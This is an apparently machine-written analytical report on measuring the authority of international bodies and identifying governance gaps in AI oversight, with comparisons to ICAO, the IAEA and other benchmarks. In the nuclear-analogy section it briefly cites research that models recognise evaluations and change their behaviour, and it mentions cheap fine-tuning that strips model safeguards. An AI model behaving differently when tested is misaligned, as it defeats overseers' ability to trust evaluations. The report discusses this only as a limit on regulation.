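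kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement expected by chance, calculated from the totals, is (30 × 28 + 10 × 12 + 10 × 10) ÷ 50², or 0.424. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.424) ÷ (1 − 0.424), or 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every code is the same, as with AI institutes. Suppose two coders both score 46 of 50 items as 0, and each scores two of the other four as 0.5 where the other coder scores 0. They agree on 92% of the items, but chance agreement is 92.3%, so kappa is −0.04.

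*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to halt AI agents, had the same difficulty because most of the incidents it coded fell into one category. It recommends reading kappa together with the raw rate of agreement. In the example, however, the low kappa also reflects a real problem, because the coders never agreed on a single power that a body actually had.

Coders also tend to agree less when questions require more judgment. In *The Law of Stop*, two coders chose the same value for 91% of incidents on a preliminary screen, 80% on how the system was stopped and 60% on feasibility. On the adapted sheet, coders will probably agree more often on whether a body can impose fines than on whether a government "must consider" its proposals. No second coder has checked the illustrative scores for AI bodies and their benchmarks, so small differences between the scores deserve little weight.

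### Recalculating ICAO's scores

Even when coders agree on every code, the result depends on how they combine the codes. ICAO is a useful test because it has several scores for the same function, depending on the body and the rule. The sheet normally has no total, but this test needs one to show the effect of unequal weights.

| Function | Standard method | Arithmetic mean | Average of powers |
|---|---|---|---|
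| Agenda setting | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Rule making | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Monitoring | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Enforcement | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| *Knowledge generation* | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Average of the five** | **0.57** | **0.69** | **0.51** |

Using the arithmetic mean of autonomy and bindingness raises ICAO's overall score to 0.69, mostly because its voluntary audits then score 0.50 from the secretariat's autonomy alone. The choice of mean matters even more for AI bodies. The British institute, for example, would score 0.17 for enforcement although it cannot penalize anyone.

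The average-of-powers method averages the scores for ICAO's rules on national airspace (0.53) and the high seas (0.75) instead of keeping only the higher one. It does the same for the Council's airspace ban (0.82) and the Assembly's suspension of voting power (0.41). ICAO's overall average falls to 0.51. If the voluntary audits also counted under monitoring, the monitoring score would drop from 0.58 to 0.29, so ICAO would lose points for running an extra programme. Zürn and colleagues note that a single body usually performs each function, so the choice of method matters less for most organizations.

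Giving monitoring and enforcement double weight raises ICAO's average under the standard method from 0.57 to 0.61. A body that scores 0 on every function averages 0 whatever the weights.

### Language models as coders

Coding laws by hand is slow. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) describes LaborBench, a test for AI tools based on the 2023 edition of that comparison. One of its questions is whether people can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

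*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial products and a research tool, STARA, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions. Recall is the share of true "yes" answers that a tool found.

| Tool | Error rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 42% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 36% | 29% |
| STARA | 17% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected | 8% | 89% |

The correction accounts for mistakes by the government's lawyers. STARA gave 181 apparently false "yes" answers, but in 135 of those cases it had found a real provision that the lawyers had missed. The 8% cannot be compared with the commercial products' figures, because nobody corrected those in the same way. Some of the researchers had helped to develop STARA. The researchers rechecked only the answers on which STARA and the lawyers disagreed, so they would not have found provisions that both had missed.

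Several of the errors would be serious in a study of authority. STARA reported a Michigan agency's power to share information about food stamps as a power to deduct food stamp debts from benefits. A similar mistake could turn a company's duty to send reports into a regulator's right to inspect the company. STARA also cited rules that were still in the statute book but applied only to old claims. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all of them at once.

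Models have done well against human coders on other political texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested them on a dataset about political violence in Pakistan, using the original coding instructions. Agreement with the original codes was 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an average of 0.46 for the study's human coders. These were not legal texts, so the result does not give an error rate for coding statutes. Developers have since released stronger models, which may make fewer mistakes.

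For now, a model is most useful as an additional coder that has to quote the article behind every code, so that a person can check each quotation quickly. Codes of 0 need a separate check because a model that misses a power has nothing to quote, and 0 is the most common code for AI bodies. Running the same model twice does not replace a second coder, since both runs may misread a clause in the same way.

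## Deciding which differences are governance gaps

An AI body has a shortfall on a function if it scores below a chosen benchmark. The shortfall is a governance gap only if there is also a reason, beyond the scores themselves, to think it matters. The size of the shortfall, and whether there is one at all, depends heavily on the benchmark.

### Subtracting the scores

The first table covers bodies that address states. Under the strict coding, the UN's scientific panel on AI scores 0 on every function, so its shortfall on each one equals the benchmark's score. The network of national AI institutes has the same shortfalls. The UN's Global Dialogue might score 0.24 for agenda setting, which would reduce its shortfalls on that function by the same amount.

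| Function | Average, International Authority Database | Basel Committee | WHO | IMF | ICAO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 0.45 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rule making | 0.32 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Monitoring | 0.14 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Enforcement | 0.17 | 0 | 0 or 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| *Knowledge generation* | Not comparable | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

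When a benchmark has several scores for rule making, the table uses the highest, so the IMF's score applies only to borrowers, ICAO's only to the high seas and the IAEA's only to safeguards.

The second table covers bodies that address firms. Each benchmark has the same score on all five functions, so it needs only one column. A negative figure means the AI body scores above the benchmark.

| AI body and function | FDA, medicines (0.58) | NRC and FAA, nuclear energy and aviation (0.82) | ECB, banks (1.00) |
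|---|---|---|---|
| British, American, German and South Korean institutes, all functions | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| EU AI Office as a unit, all functions | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| European Commission, rule making | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| European Commission, other functions | −0.24 | 0 | 0.18 |

Two bodies can have a difference of 0 and still offer different protection. The Commission matches the US nuclear regulator on four functions, but only the nuclear regulator works by prior licensing.

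### How the benchmark sets the size of the shortfall

An AI body without enforcement powers scores 0.17 below the average organization in the International Authority Database on enforcement, and 1.00 below the strongest. A body without monitoring powers scores 0.14 below the average on monitoring, and 1.00 below the strongest. A critic of the UN's AI bodies could accurately cite the gap to the strongest organization, and a defender could accurately cite the smaller gap to the average.

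A score of 0 is about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for enforcement, 0.8 below it for monitoring, and 1.1 below it for both agenda setting and rule making. Compared with other international organizations, the UN's AI bodies are therefore most unusual in how little say they have over agendas and rules.

Public debate tends to start from the strongest examples of international regulation. In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The four well-known organizations with binding powers in the first table (the IAEA, ICAO, WHO and the IMF) average 0.75 for monitoring, more than five times the database's average. For enforcement they average 0.50 or 0.58, depending on WHO's score, about three times the database's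 average.

Some of that difference comes from the coding, because the database and the adapted sheet use different tests. The rest probably reflects how people choose precedents. People think of the IAEA because it has inspectors, and nobody proposes an organization without inspectors as a model for inspection. Zürn and colleagues call it an open question whether prominent organizations have more authority in general. But anyone who picks a precedent because it has a certain power will find that a body without that power falls short. Adding the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force, which all score 0 on monitoring, cuts the average from 0.75 to 0.43.

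It is also a mistake to combine the best scores of several organizations into one benchmark. The IAEA scores 1.00 for monitoring and ICAO scores 0.82 for enforcement, but no organization coded here has both scores. A benchmark that combined them would hold an AI body to a standard that none of these organizations meets.

The database's average is also a biased benchmark, because it includes organizations for coffee and fisheries, where cheating does less damage than the diversion of nuclear material. The average is useful for judging how unusual a proposal is, but a body that deals with a comparable danger is a better benchmark for judging whether the proposed powers would be enough. A published comparison should give figures for both.

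### Four kinds of shortfall

Two oversight bodies can have the same shortfall in authority but need different reforms. Comparing their autonomy and bindingness separately shows most of the difference, and records of their staffing and past use of their powers show the rest.

| Kind of shortfall | How to recognize it | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mandate** | No legal text gives the body the task | UN panel, monitoring | Assign the task to this body or another |
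| **A mandate that does not bind** | The body has the task, but addressees may refuse or ignore it | UK institute, testing models | Oblige addressees to give access or respond |
| **Binding power without independence** | Bindingness is above 0, but a government or political leaders control decisions | South Korea's science ministry, enforcement | Protect tenure, budget or individual decisions |
| **Power without capacity** | The score is high, but staff are few or the body rarely acts when it has grounds to | EU AI Office, evaluating models | Provide staff, money and computing power |

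National AI institutes mostly have shortfalls of the first two kinds. Schwab and colleagues identified 31 bodies with AI-specific mandates in the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Only four had enforcement powers, and one of those had only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill. The researchers think an institute's mandate determines whether its findings have consequences, so better reports would not solve the problem.

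To close the AI Office's shortfall of 0.24 against the US nuclear regulator, the EU would have to let the office decide cases without the commissioners. That would make it harder for politicians to protect a company, but also harder for voters to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision.

Subtracting the formal scores does not reveal a lack of capacity. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated several of the same arrangements on whether outside authorities can correct or halt AI systems. Rost rated the FDA's rules for AI medical devices "strong", the EU AI Act "adequate" and the UK institute "failing". On the adapted sheet, the Commission scores level with or ahead of the FDA on enforcement. The order differs partly because Rost considered whether EU countries had the means to enforce the Act. By early 2025, only three of the 27 had designated both of the national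 authorities it requires. The ratings are one person's judgment and predate the Commission's power to fine model developers, but they do reflect this lack of capacity.

Choosing the wrong remedy wastes money or political effort. Hiring more testers would not give the UK institute access to a developer's systems if the developer refused. A Commission unit of about 40 people that has to deal with more than 30 companies would gain little from more legal powers.

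### Testing whether a shortfall matters

A missing power matters only if it could reduce the risk in question. The value of enforcement, for example, depends on how a model reaches its users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. If the developer hosts the model, a regulator can order the developer to stop customers from doing such retraining. That order achieves little once people have downloaded an open-weight model, so the power to examine models before publication matters more for open-weight models.

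A difference may not be a governance gap, because another body may already do the job. Schwab and colleagues recorded 144 bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Existing regulators can have considerable influence. For instance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued formally non-binding guidance on AI, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

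However, borrowed powers keep their original limits. A financial supervisor can act only on the firms it licenses, and a duty to report fraud applies only when there is fraud. A serious AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment might not have to be reported to anyone. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain has twelve binding provisions relevant to general-purpose AI. All are in laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the company that provides the model.

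It also matters whether those subject to the power would accept it. Even the nuclear benchmark depends partly on consent. In November 2026 the head of the IAEA called the inspection terms of a planned US–Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory", although they leave out the Additional Protocol (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Six days later, Euronews reported that the UN Secretary-General had urged governments to establish AI safeguards within a year (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His appeal shows demand for safeguards, but it does not show whether the governments subject to them would accept them.

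A shortfall in an oversight body's authority is a governance gap if the missing power is needed and nothing else can substitute for it. Whether governments would accept the power affects which remedies are realistic. A government's refusal to allow inspections does not make them unnecessary, and it may be a sign that the government has something to hide.

| Shortfall | Is the function needed? | Does another body perform it? | Would addressees accept it? | Result |
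|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK institute, monitoring before release** | Yes, because a recall may come too late | No | Some developers cooperate, but ministers oppose a general testing requirement | Gap |
| **German institute, enforcement** | Yes | The Commission, for models on the EU market | The powers are already in EU law | No gap for those models |
| **UN panel, enforcement** | No, because its task is to assess research | Not relevant | Not relevant | No gap in the panel |
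| **UN bodies, monitoring** | Yes, if a model developed in one country can harm others | Only in part | The United States opposes central international control | Gap without an agreed remedy |

These verdicts are illustrative, like the codes. Someone who thinks companies' own tests are reliable would answer "no" in the first row and find no gap.

### Can AI be compared with nuclear energy?

Many researchers doubt that the IAEA is a suitable benchmark. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common objections in these works are that AI is intangible software, that private companies dominate its development, and that it changes faster than institutions can respond. Governments also lack a shared view of AI's risks like the view of nuclear risks that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

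Rost makes the objection about software more precise. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but there is nothing similar to count for AI capabilities. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Models can also recognize tests and change their behaviour, and Rost cites research in which they detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. This weakens the comparison with medicines too, because a drug works the same way whether or not it is in a trial. Regulators may therefore learn less from a legal right to examine a model than from the same right over a reactor or a drug.

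Supporters of the comparison reply that inspectors could count chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training a model takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, even if the trained model is intangible. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield would start with tests by national institutes, then agree common standards, check compliance remotely and finally try out inspections of data centres. The IAEA also began modestly, with safeguards covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

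Chips are an imperfect substitute for uranium, however. They are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and a finished model can be copied without any new chips. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the argument. Gomes points to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 despite strict US limits on chip exports, as evidence that controlling hardware alone cannot stop developers from building highly capable models. Inspectors can also learn from counting chips how much training a developer could do, but not what the resulting model can do.

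Gomes still favours oversight through hardware and describes how enforcement could rise in stages:

1. Chips produce automatic records of large training runs, and officials review them at set intervals.
2. Unusual activity, a missed report or a credible tip leads to closer scrutiny.
3. A developer that breaks the rules must correct the problem and accept extra monitoring.
4. If the breach continues, the developer loses its certification and some access to certified infrastructure.
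5. Serious or repeated breaches go to a separate international body, and states can respond with export controls.

On the adapted sheet, this scheme would get 0.5 for enforcement bindingness, because the overseer itself could only issue corrective orders and withdraw benefits. The harshest penalties would again depend on states. If a governing board decided by simple majority, the score would be 0.58, the same as the IAEA's.

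Oversight can also start from developers or incidents. Belfield expects that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, and a duty on a named company does not depend on counting its chips. Incident reports avoid having to measure capabilities because they concern events that have already happened, but for the same reason they cannot replace checks before release.

Private ownership of AI companies is mainly a reason to choose benchmarks from the table of bodies that address firms, since drug companies, airlines and many nuclear operators are private too. Speed is a more serious objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build, and Belfield accepts that AI institutions may take as long. This counts most against treaties that need ratification for every change. ICAO's council can amend its standards by vote,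 although even that may be slow for an industry that releases new models every few months.

The objections therefore leave the nuclear comparison reasonably strong for monitoring large training runs but weak for judging what a model can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents for commitments that inspectors can verify. Hatz suggests that a precedent can be useful even when it does not transfer, because it shows designers what to avoid. For example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

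### When more authority backfires

Closing a gap can create new problems. Zürn and colleagues warn that unless organizations are sufficiently accountable and transparent, their growing authority may provoke strong resistance, which in the most serious cases leads member states to leave.

*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) used data on 493 organizations from 1945 to 2014 to study withdrawals. It found that states were more likely to leave organizations with pooled or delegated authority, and that the effect was stronger for democracies. Its explanation is that a government without a veto may have to accept decisions its voters dislike. Britain, for instance, left UNESCO in 1985 after most members rejected its reform proposals.

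The evidence is observational, and withdrawals are rare. An earlier study of 188 withdrawals in the same period pointed to geopolitics as the main cause. States may also react to authority that an organization does not have, as the United States did when it rejected the WHO's new health rules. Keeping an AI body weak may therefore not protect it from backlash.

The risk of withdrawal is especially important for AI because so few countries host the leading developers. If an AI organization introduced majority voting and the United States then left, the organization's score would rise even though its rules would cover far fewer of the most capable models. Leaving can also be easy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on 90 days' notice, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) cites North Korea's departure in 2003 as evidence that the consequences are limited.

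Governments can also abuse strong powers. Gomes warns that they could use controls built into chips to spy on legitimate research, hold back commercial rivals or deny computing power to political opponents. Restrictions can also lead people to hide their activity. In 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that people will evade export controls on hardware, but it can't be used to estimate how many would evade an AI inspectorate.

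Gomes proposes that several parties should have to approve any use of the strongest controls, that tamper-evident logs should record each use, and that the powers should expire unless governments renew them. Some safeguards of this kind would lower a body's score. Enforcement would score 0.71 if the head of a secretariat could suspend a developer's certification alone, but 0.53 if a governing board had to approve the suspension by a two-thirds vote. The designers would have chosen that shortfall of 0.18 to prevent abuse, and removing it would make the body more dangerous.
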